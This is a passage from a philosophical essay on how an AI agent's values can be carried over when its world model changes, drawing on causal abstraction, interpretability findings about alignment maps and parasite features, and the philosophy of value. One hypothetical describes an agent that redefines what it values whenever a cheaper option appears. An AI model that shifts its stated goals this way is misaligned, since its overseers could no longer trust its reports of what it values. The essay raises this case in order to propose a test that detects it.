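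With no moves, cell 1 fits the left end and cell 5 fits the right end. In cells 2, 3 and 4 the agent sees neither end, so each of them fits both of the old middle states.

In the old model, one step left from the left middle leads to the left end, and one step right from the right middle leads to the right end. Cell 2 matches the left middle, and cell 4 matches the right middle. Cell 3 matches no old state, because neither step from it leads to an end, and every old state has at least one step that does.

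In the old model, two moves right from the left middle lead to the right end, but from cell 2 they lead only to cell 4, so cell 2 now fails the test. Cell 4 fails for the same reason when the moves go left. The two ends still pass.

Three steps left from the old right end lead to the left end, but three steps left from cell 5 lead to cell 2, where the agent sees neither end. So cells 5 and 1 both fail.

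| Most moves allowed | Sequences compared | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | left end | either middle | either middle | either middle | right end |
| 1 | 3 | left end | left middle | none | right middle | right end |
| 2 | 7 | left end | none | none | none | right end |
| 3 | 15 | none | none | none | none | none |

With three moves, nothing in the new model counts as the right end, so the agent has nothing left to value. Longer sequences cannot make any cell count again, because adding powers to S never adds realizers.

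Suppose that cell 5 had passed the test for sequences of every length. Whatever an agent starting there did, it would have seen what the old model predicted, so it could never have discovered that the model was wrong. But the agent can reach every cell from every other, so it can find the evidence against the old model from any starting cell, and no cell can pass for every length. More generally, if S contains everything that a mistaken model predicts about a state, the new world will often contain nothing that satisfies S.

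One remedy is to include fewer powers in S. If the right end is defined only as the place where the agent sees the right end, S contains one power, and only cell 5 has it. But in the old corridor the right end was also the only place exactly three steps from the left end. Someone who defined it by that distance would include two powers in S. The agent sees neither end after two steps left, and it sees the left end after three. Only cell 4 has both powers, so the answer that de Blanc would accept at a stretch is correct for an agent that cares about distance from the left end. The old model gave its agent no reason to distinguish the two goals, since one cell satisfied both, and nothing in the new model shows which goal the agent had.

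### How much error should we allow?

We could instead keep the full set of powers and tolerate some errors, as Lewis did with near misses. The next table shows, for each cell and each old state, how many of the 15 sequences of up to three moves they agree on.

| New cell | Left end | Left middle | Right middle | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
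| 4 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 13 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 14 |

If we assign each cell to the old state it matches best, we get de Blanc's map again, including the nearly even split for cell 3. Two quite different methods agree, which is encouraging, although both rely on the same moves and observations.

A fixed tolerance works less well. If we allow one error, every cell except cell 3 has exactly one counterpart. If we allow two, cell 4 also counts as the right end, because it differs from the old right end only when the agent either makes no moves or steps left and then right. An agent with this rule could stop one cell short and regard its goal as achieved. If we allow three, cell 3 finally has a match, but it matches both middle states.

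The right tolerance also depends on how far ahead we look. Suppose we start the old model in any state and the new one in any cell, and give both the same long random sequence of moves. Because of the walls, the new model's cell number eventually either equals the old model's or is one higher. After that, the two observations differ one time in ten on average. For long enough sequences, every cell therefore agrees with every old state about 90 percent of the time. A tolerance of 5 percent would then reject every cell for every role, and a tolerance of 15 percent would accept every cell for every role.

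An agent could avoid this by giving short sequences more weight. De Blanc's score in effect does so, since it compares the models only one move at a time. But then somebody has to choose the weights as well as the tolerance. Choosing the best match removes the need for a tolerance, but it always finds a counterpart, because some cell would match a right end best even if the new world contained nothing like one.

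### Matching models under intervention

So far, "move left" has meant the same thing in both models. But an agent that replaces classical physics with quantum physics may have to translate its actions as well as its states. Researchers who study causal abstraction have worked on this problem, though usually to understand a system at two levels of detail rather than to preserve anyone's values.

A causal model consists of variables and an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of others. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations with fixed values, as when someone removes a light bulb and thereby sets the variable "bulb on" to 0. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when a detailed model and a coarse one can both describe the same system. Their answer uses a map τ from detailed states to coarse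 ones and a map ω from detailed interventions to coarse ones. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model.

When the models involve chance, the two sides are probability distributions. Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one detailed intervention, and ω must preserve the order in which interventions build on one another. If the new world model is the more detailed one, τ plays the same role as de Blanc's φ.

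Total cholesterol is an example of a failed transformation. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease and got conflicting results from different diets. Rubenstein and colleagues explain that total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the disease. Two diets can raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the heart, so no coarse model with only the total can be right about both. But they also prove that we can replace many variables in a linear model with their average if each has the same total effect on the variables it influences. This gives us a reason internal to the model, which earlier sections lacked, for grouping some configurations together and keeping others apart.

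The four-cell corridor isn't an exact transformation of the five-cell one if moves and observations keep their meanings. Cell 2 must map to the left middle cell, because a step left from it leads to the left end, and cell 4 must likewise map to the right middle cell. A step left from cell 3 leads to cell 2, so cell 3 would have to map to the right middle cell. But a step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, so cell 3 would also have to map to the left middle cell.

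Exactness can be too easy to achieve as well as too hard. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that two completely unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other if the only allowed intervention is doing nothing and one set of background conditions is certain in each model. Beckers and Halpern explain that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide differences between the models, and so can choosing the intervention map ω separately from the state map τ. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), which uses another framework, avoids the problem with probabilities by requiring interventions to match independently of them.

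Beckers and Halpern respond with a series of stricter definitions:

1. A uniform transformation has to work for every probability distribution over the background conditions of the detailed model.
2. In an abstraction, τ must cover every coarse state, and τ itself determines which interventions correspond.
3. A strong abstraction also allows every intervention on the coarse model.
4. A constructive abstraction sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each coarse variable, with a further group for any variables it ignores.

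In one of their examples, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of the same group respond to two advertisements in the same way. A coarse model can replace the 99 votes with one total for each group, so we know which voters to look at to find whatever realizes each total.

Stricter definitions still leave some freedom in how two models are matched. Rubenstein and colleagues say they have no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two given models can have more than one alignment between them. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), exactness shows that two models agree under corresponding interventions, but not where the detailed model represents each coarse variable. An agent that values a particular coarse variable needs to know where the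 detailed model represents it.

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. If so, coarse variables would always have separate groups of realizers. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many definitions in the literature are special cases of a single one, but an agent still has to decide which special case to use.

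### When every map fits

We can relax ω in the corridor to see how much depends on it (again, this is not de Blanc's calculation). Cells 2 and 3 together now count as the left middle, cell 4 counts as the right middle, and the ends count as themselves. The old "move left" becomes "keep walking left until you reach a different old state or a wall", and "move right" changes in the same way. The match is now exact. Three old moves left from cell 5 take the agent to cell 4, then to cell 3, and then through cell 2 to the left end, as the old model predicted. The right end passes the test for sequences of any length.

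Unfortunately, many other maps become exact too. The agent can walk from any cell to any other, so we can translate an old move as walking to some cell that represents the state the move should lead to. This works for every map that gives each old state at least one cell. There are ten ways to choose which two of the five cells share a state and 24 ways to assign the four states, which makes 240 maps. In 180 of them, standing in cell 5 does not count as being at the right end.

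The agent's eyesight solves the problem here. If we also require each cell to look like the state it represents, only six maps remain. All six place the right end in cell 5 and differ only in the middle. Eyesight would not help an agent that valued something it couldn't directly observe.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result of this kind about neural networks. Researchers who want to know how a network solves a task often propose an algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. The variables rarely correspond to single neurons. So the researchers first apply an alignment map, which redescribes the activity of a layer in new coordinates without losing any information, and then look for each variable in its own group of coordinates. To check a proposed match, they do the following:

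1. Run the network on two inputs.
2. Take the coordinates that are supposed to hold a variable, and replace their values in the first run with those from the second.
3. Convert the result back into neural activity and let the network finish.
4. See whether its answer is the one the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

The proportion of correct answers is the interchange intervention accuracy. The theorem says that with no restriction on the alignment map, some map makes the match perfect for any network and any algorithm for the task, given five assumptions:

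- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that would lead to each possible output.
- The network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, every layer preserves the information in the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute from it whatever the algorithm would have computed. The network can also produce every output, so the map can make it give the required answer. The theorem doesn't show that the map could be learned from limited data.

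The experiments show that such maps can often be learned, even for a network that can't solve the task. In one task, a language model reads a sentence such as "Ana and Ben found a key, and Ben gave it to" and has to supply the other name. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only those with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task. Yet a non-linear alignment map reached 100 percent accuracy in randomly initialized models, which had learned nothing. In the model with 410 million parameters, which began to master the task around training step 3,000, the most complex map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage of training.

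In a second task, a network is given two pairs of objects and must decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer of a small network, which suggested that the relevant variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to its maximum in every layer. Randomly initialized networks reached more than 80 percent. One algorithm, which copies the first object before computing the answer, stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map. The researchers attribute this to a map that was not powerful enough, so the result shows a gap between the maps that exist in principle and those that training finds.

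These results bear on what "has the power" means in the subset test. If an agent may redescribe both states and interventions however it likes, then requiring a configuration to have the right effects under the redescribed interventions is hardly a constraint. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the theorem with arguments by Putnam and John Searle that simple definitions of computation make implementing a computation trivial. Many philosophers hoped to block those arguments by requiring the right causal structure. The theorem is stronger than those arguments because it applies even when the match has to hold under interventions.

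### Can we rule out the bad maps?

The theorem's conclusion does not hold if only linear maps are allowed, and in the experiments the accuracy of linear maps followed the networks' real performance more closely than the accuracy of non-linear maps did. But Sutter and colleagues point out that networks may encode some information non-linearly, and say they cannot formally justify the intuition that linear maps are the right ones. They call the choice between missing such information and making the method vacuous the "non-linear representation dilemma".

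World models raise a further difficulty, because whether a map is linear depends on the variables we start with. One of Beckers and Halpern's examples derives an object's kinetic energy, ½mv², from its mass m and velocity v, which is not a linear function of m and v. If the detailed model listed the energy of each particle instead, the total energy would be a sum, which is linear. An agent restricted to linear maps might therefore keep or lose a category such as warmth depending on how somebody wrote down the new physics, although both versions describe the same world. This comes close to violating the requirement that verdicts not depend on labels.

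Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements an algorithm under any alignment map, however strange, because we can use such a map to control the network. But they think the strange maps lack explanatory value. We seldom want to explain only the behaviour we have already observed, and a good explanation should also help us predict what the system will do with new inputs.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the intuition against strange maps with two circuits that compare two pairs of objects. In the first circuit, one gate checks whether the first pair match, another checks the second pair, and a third compares the two results. In the second circuit, the first gate still checks the first pair, but the second gate computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the third gate copies it. No gate in this circuit checks only the second pair, but the second pair match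 exactly when the first two gates have the same value, so a suitable map can recover the missing variable. To set the first pair's variable without disturbing the second's, we would have to rewire the second gate so that it depended only on the second pair. Geiger and colleagues grant that one might feel strongly that the second circuit doesn't implement the first, but they treat this as an intuition about good explanation.

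Some evidence suggests that generalization separates good maps from bad ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its accuracy was low. An agent could likewise fit a translation map to some situations and check it on others, which would probably eliminate many of the worst maps. However, the researchers could check their map because the algorithm gave them the correct answer for every new sentence. An agent can check whether a translated model still predicts its observations, but it has no correct answer to consult about whether an unfamiliar configuration is warm or in pain. Two maps can predict equally well and give different answers to that question, as the six maps did about the middle of the corridor.

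*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment that shows how even a simple alignment map can mislead. A model uses the right verb for singular and plural subjects. It is then given an extra neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but this neuron connects to nothing further on, so it cannot affect any output. An alignment map can still use a direction halfway between this neuron's activity and the activity that controls the verb. Replacing the value along that direction then changes "is" to "are" when the subject changes from a man to a woman. The model appears to have a feature by which gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, but it has no such feature.

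They then found such "parasite features" in real language models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In one case the target was the nonsensical rule about gender and verbs. In another it was the carried digit in two-digit addition, which researchers had considered a plausible feature of Llama 3.1 8B. The map could control the model's answers as if it had found the carried digit, yet removing the two dimensions it used lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This is strong evidence that the model did not rely on those dimensions, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient.

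A parasite feature resembles the warm stone that could make a person wince, except that here the alignment map supplies the wiring. The feature seems to have both the right causes, since it varies with the subject's gender, and the right effects, since changing it changes the verb. So adding causes to the definition, as Kim did, would not exclude it. The feature lacks a connection between these causes and effects that operates when nobody is intervening.

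An agent could therefore require that a configuration's powers appear when the world runs normally, and not only under interventions defined by the agent's translation map. The corridor's right end would pass this test if the agent described moves in the ordinary way and put only what it sees there into S. For less familiar categories, the agent would first have to work out which interactions in its new model count as normal, and quantum physics alone will not settle that.

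## Does everything that passes the test have the value?

Suppose the agent has chosen S well and knows which interactions in its new model are normal, so that every configuration in R(S) belongs to the category. De Blanc's method then assigns each one a value. If φ maps two new states to the same old state o, both get the utility U(o), however much they differ in ways the old model couldn't describe. This assumes that whatever made the category worth valuing is present in all its members.

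### Two flours

Imagine an agent that feeds a village and values food, which it defines by the powers to relieve hunger and give a person energy. Its new model describes two flours, A and B, that each have both powers. B also damages the nerves of anyone who eats it daily for several months. B is clearly food, since people who eat it stop being hungry and can work all day.

If each meal has a utility of 1, and a day's work yields 100 meals of flour A or 101 of flour B, the agent will make only B. A larger choice of foods could lead the agent to make a more dangerous one, because there are more ways to make food with little work if it doesn't have to be harmless. The food that takes the least work out of a thousand is therefore probably more dangerous than one picked at random. On Shoemaker's account, every realizer of a multiply realizable property has extra powers, and nothing ensures that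 they are desirable.

The agent presumably values health as well as food, so it could avoid familiar harms. If the old model had states in which people lose the feeling in their legs, φ should map a village that lives on flour B to one of those, and the agent would avoid B because that state has low utility. But suppose the old model recorded only whether people are fed and whether they can work, and flour B slowly erases their memories of childhood. U∘φ cannot give memory any weight, because the old states don't distinguish what people remember.

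We could also let the agent list forbidden powers. If F is the set of powers that a member must lack, the rule becomes

R(S, F) = {K : S ⊆ Pow(K) and F ∩ Pow(K) = ∅}.

This would help with categories such as "disarmed", which the original test handled badly. For food it is too strict, because nearly everything can injure someone in some circumstances. Flour A can choke a child, and a cloud of it can explode near a flame. It would be better to weigh the extra powers:

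V(K) = v(S) + Σ w(c), for every power c that is in Pow(K) but not in S.

Here v(S) is the value of having the defining powers, and the weight w(c) is the value, positive or negative, of an extra power in the circumstances the agent expects. If v(S) is 1 and the power to damage nerves has a weight of −5, flour B is worth −4. (A more realistic formula would allow powers to cancel each other, as a poison and its antidote do.) Giving every member of the category the same utility means setting all the weights to zero. The subset account doesn't determine what the weights should be.

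### Dresses, hats and wilderness

People also value some things for reasons largely unrelated to what those things can do. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, call a thing's value intrinsic if it depends only on the thing's internal properties, including how its parts are related. They argue that some things have final value, meaning they are valuable for their own sake, without that value being intrinsic. Princess Diana's dress may be valuable because it belonged to Diana, and a wilderness because no human has touched it, and neither fact is internal to the thing.

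A perfect copy of Diana's dress fits as well and looks the same. The original's power to delight an admirer who asks where it came from doesn't set it apart, because the copy would delight an admirer who got a false answer. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen consider the similar suggestion that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to Diana. They grant that a wish for this connection may help explain why someone values the dress, but deny that the person therefore values it only as a means. The wilderness example supports their view, because we could go on valuing the wilderness even if nobody could ever visit it.

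An agent can require the dress to have the right history as well as the right powers, as it would for a banknote. Rarity is harder to handle. If many of Napoleon's hats still exist, each may be worth considerably less. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen take an older example from the philosopher Beardsley, in which a rare stamp loses its value when the post office prints a few hundred million more. The new stamps have the right powers and come from the right post office, so they all belong to the category. If each of n stamps is worth 1/n, their total value is 1 for any n, but an agent that gave every stamp a utility of 1 would expect to gain 999 by printing 999 more.

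The powers account does better with an example from Christine Korsgaard. People may value a gorgeously enamelled frying pan partly for its own sake, but only if it is useful. A pan that couldn't fry would lack this value, so the test correctly rejects it. However, many plain pans would pass the test yet lack the value, since being useful isn't enough to have it.

Another difficulty is that utility functions apply to states of the world, not to dresses, so the agent has to replace the value of the dress with the value of some state. Some philosophers think we can always do this by assigning the value to the state of affairs in which Diana's dress exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this state matters only because the dress does. They add that it is unclear which state to choose. It might be good that the dress exists, or that it continues to exist, or it might only be bad if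 someone wilfully destroyed it. An agent that valued the dress's existence would have had a reason to buy Diana more dresses, while one that only counted wilful destruction as bad would just have a reason not to burn the ones she had.

### How pain feels

Many people think that pain is bad because of how it feels, which philosophers call its phenomenal character. Wilson discusses an objection from Sven Walter, who argues that a mental feature's phenomenal character could make it something over and above a physical feature, even if its powers are a proper subset of the physical feature's powers. The corresponding worry for the subset test is that the Martian state might cause wincing and avoidance without hurting.

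Unlike a quiddity, the feeling of pain is known to anyone who has been in pain, and it may be what they want to prevent.

Wilson's reply to Walter is the Phenomenal Incorporation Thesis, which holds that a mental feature's powers fully incorporate its phenomenal character. The reason is that differences in how states feel make causal differences. This is plausible for Anna, who would describe a throbbing pain and a stinging pain differently and might treat them differently too. If q(K) is how a state K feels, the thesis implies that

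if q(K) ≠ q(K′), then Pow(K) ≠ Pow(K′).

Two states with exactly the same powers must therefore feel the same. But C-fibre firing and the Martian state share only two powers, E and F, so they could feel very different, or the Martian state could feel like nothing at all. To rule this out, the agent would have to add to S all the powers that the feeling of pain contributes, and the thesis doesn't identify them. The power to make a creature say that it hurts is an obvious candidate, but a tape recorder could be wired up to do the same.

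Another of Wilson's arguments suggests these powers may be hard to discover. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who learns every physical fact about human colour vision while confined to a black-and-white room. When Mary comes out and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new, so Jackson concluded that there are facts besides the physical ones. Wilson replies that Mary did not know every physical fact, because some physical facts can be known only by someone who has had the relevant experience. If that is right, an agent that has never felt pain might work out every effect the Martian state has on tubes, gauges and limbs and still not know whether the state hurts.

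Wilson also rejects David Chalmers's argument from zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically just like us but have no experiences. Wilson thinks that conceiving of zombies doesn't show that they are possible. In a review of *Metaphysical Emergence*, the book in which Wilson makes these arguments, Baysan wonders what Mary and the zombies have to do with whether consciousness brings new causal powers. The question is fair, so even a complete answer to Jackson and Chalmers would not establish the Phenomenal Incorporation Thesis.

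Baysan also mentions a view on which phenomenal properties ground the powers that physics describes. If so, powers depend on feelings, and we would need a further argument that the same powers could not depend on different feelings.

### Values that rest on a mistake

An agent may also have valued a category only because it misunderstood what the category was. In *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay on Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He thinks they should conclude that warm water is as warm as ever and that they now know what its warmth consists of, rather than despair because there is "really" no heat. In his view, if X turns out to consist of Y, Y by default takes over X's role in the utility function.

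Yudkowsky presents this as a claim about what we should value, which physics alone cannot establish. Someone confused about heat could end up valuing disordered motion or stop caring about warmth altogether. Both outcomes are consistent, and a person who had reached either would see no reason to switch. The argument for the first appeals to people still undecided, who will probably agree that it isn't sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

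The default also needs a single Y. If people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers along with that of a fireplace, and then discovered that the two were different, they might decide that there are two valuable kinds of warmth, or they might feel differently about one of them. A chili and a fire can both make a person feel hot, but only the fire can melt ice. The subset test gives an answer once we have S, but it doesn't help people decide whether melting ice had anything to do with what they valued.

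Sometimes the value itself contains the mistake. Suppose people had believed that heat is a fluid called caloric, and had concluded that caloric is what makes warm things good. After learning there is no such fluid, they could look for the thing most like it, which might be electricity. Arbital's alternative is to go back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and attach those to the new physics. Applied to the subset test, this means removing from S any power that people attributed to heat only because of the mistaken theory. The power to melt ice stays, since people had seen fires melt ice long before anyone proposed caloric.

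This rule is useful, but it would sometimes remove too much. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology seems to have helped cause opposition to slavery. People who came to think God does not exist would not want to discard their belief in equal rights merely because it grew out of a belief in God. He lists several policies, from keeping every explicit moral theory that doesn't need an enormous stretch to keeping only the feelings that came before any theory. All are internally consistent, and he doesn't choose between them.

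Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, is less confident that a rescue is always possible. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its world model contains coins, furniture and pets, until a prankster replaces that model with particle physics. The robot then crashes because its utility function only works on a list of everyday objects. Dai thinks that people are in a similar position. In our everyday models, being in pain and being oneself are like labels attached to a person, but physics has no such labels. We manage by keeping the everyday model and consulting physics only when we need to. Dai calls this clever but doubts that it would still work in a future with vast numbers of copies of people, or with group minds that have no clear boundaries.

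Copies are a problem for the subset test too. Suppose a selfish agent defines itself by its powers, such as remembering its past and carrying out its plans. If somebody copies the agent perfectly, both individuals have all the powers in S. The old model had exactly one thing labeled "self", so the agent never had to decide whether it valued that thing for its powers or for being the only one.

Dai says a translation has to be principled enough to satisfy the many people who dislike arbitrary moral choices. Evolution put our models together from miscellaneous parts, so there may be no such translation, and some existential angst would then be legitimate. Dai doesn't count losing one's faith as a severe crisis, since a model without gods is much like a model with them. A reader objected in the comments that the loss would matter enormously to someone whose only moral principle was to do what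 God wants. The reader has a point, because a small change in a model can remove everything the utility function depended on.

### Can the agent's reasons choose the powers?

A defender of the powers account can reply that these troubles come from choosing S without asking why the agent valued the category. The village agent wanted food to keep people alive and well. Given that reason, S includes relieving hunger and giving energy, nerve damage has a large negative weight, and the loss of childhood memories is a harm even though the old model had no place for it. Someone who wanted warmth to avoid freezing has no use for caloric or chilies. The agent's reasons might even determine how finely to describe an effect, which nothing in the new model could determine.

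Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen make this reply more precise by distinguishing what a thing's value depends on from what gives it that value. The position on a chessboard determines whether a move is legal, but only because people adopted the rules of chess. Similarly, an agent's preferences may be what gives food its value, but that value depends on features of the food, so "being wanted by the agent" doesn't belong in S. They add that our preferences, if they confer value, can confer it even on things in possible worlds where we would have preferred something else. An agent that reasoned this way could not make flour B good by altering itself to want flour B.

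It remains to be seen whether this satisfies the earlier demand that a verdict not depend on which verdict anyone wants. A test for what an agent values obviously has to depend on what it values. It should not depend on which configurations are cheap. If r stands for the agent's reasons and p for the prices of the configurations, we can require that

S(r, p) = S(r, p′) for any two sets of prices p and p′.

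An agent violates this condition if, when flour B is cheaper, it says it only ever wanted energy, but when flour A is cheaper, it says it cares about nerves. We can detect this by swapping the prices and asking again.

However, an agent may have no reason for what it values. The agent in de Blanc's corridor, for example, has no reason for valuing the right end, so asking for one wouldn't tell us which definition of the right end to use. Reasons are also stated in the old model's vocabulary. The village agent wants people to be well, so it needs a test for being well. That test will probably refer to pain, and the reason pain matters may be how it feels.

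The hardest cases are those in which people discover a reason only after seeing the test's verdict. The villagers might not know that they valued their childhood memories until the flour had erased a neighbour's. If they then gave memory a weight, they would be changing the test because they disliked its result. The Arbital essay similarly suggests that, since we can't predict which policy for rescuing values would turn out well, one person should look at the results, and that person's horror should be decisive. It also gives a counterargument: the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little later people value a glorious death in battle.

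The villagers' change of mind still seems better than that of an agent that decides it likes flour B after learning its price, because the villagers are responding to something the flour does to people. But being cheap to make also affects people, since it leaves them more time for other things, and we can't tell from a list of the flour's powers which of these effects should be allowed to change the test.
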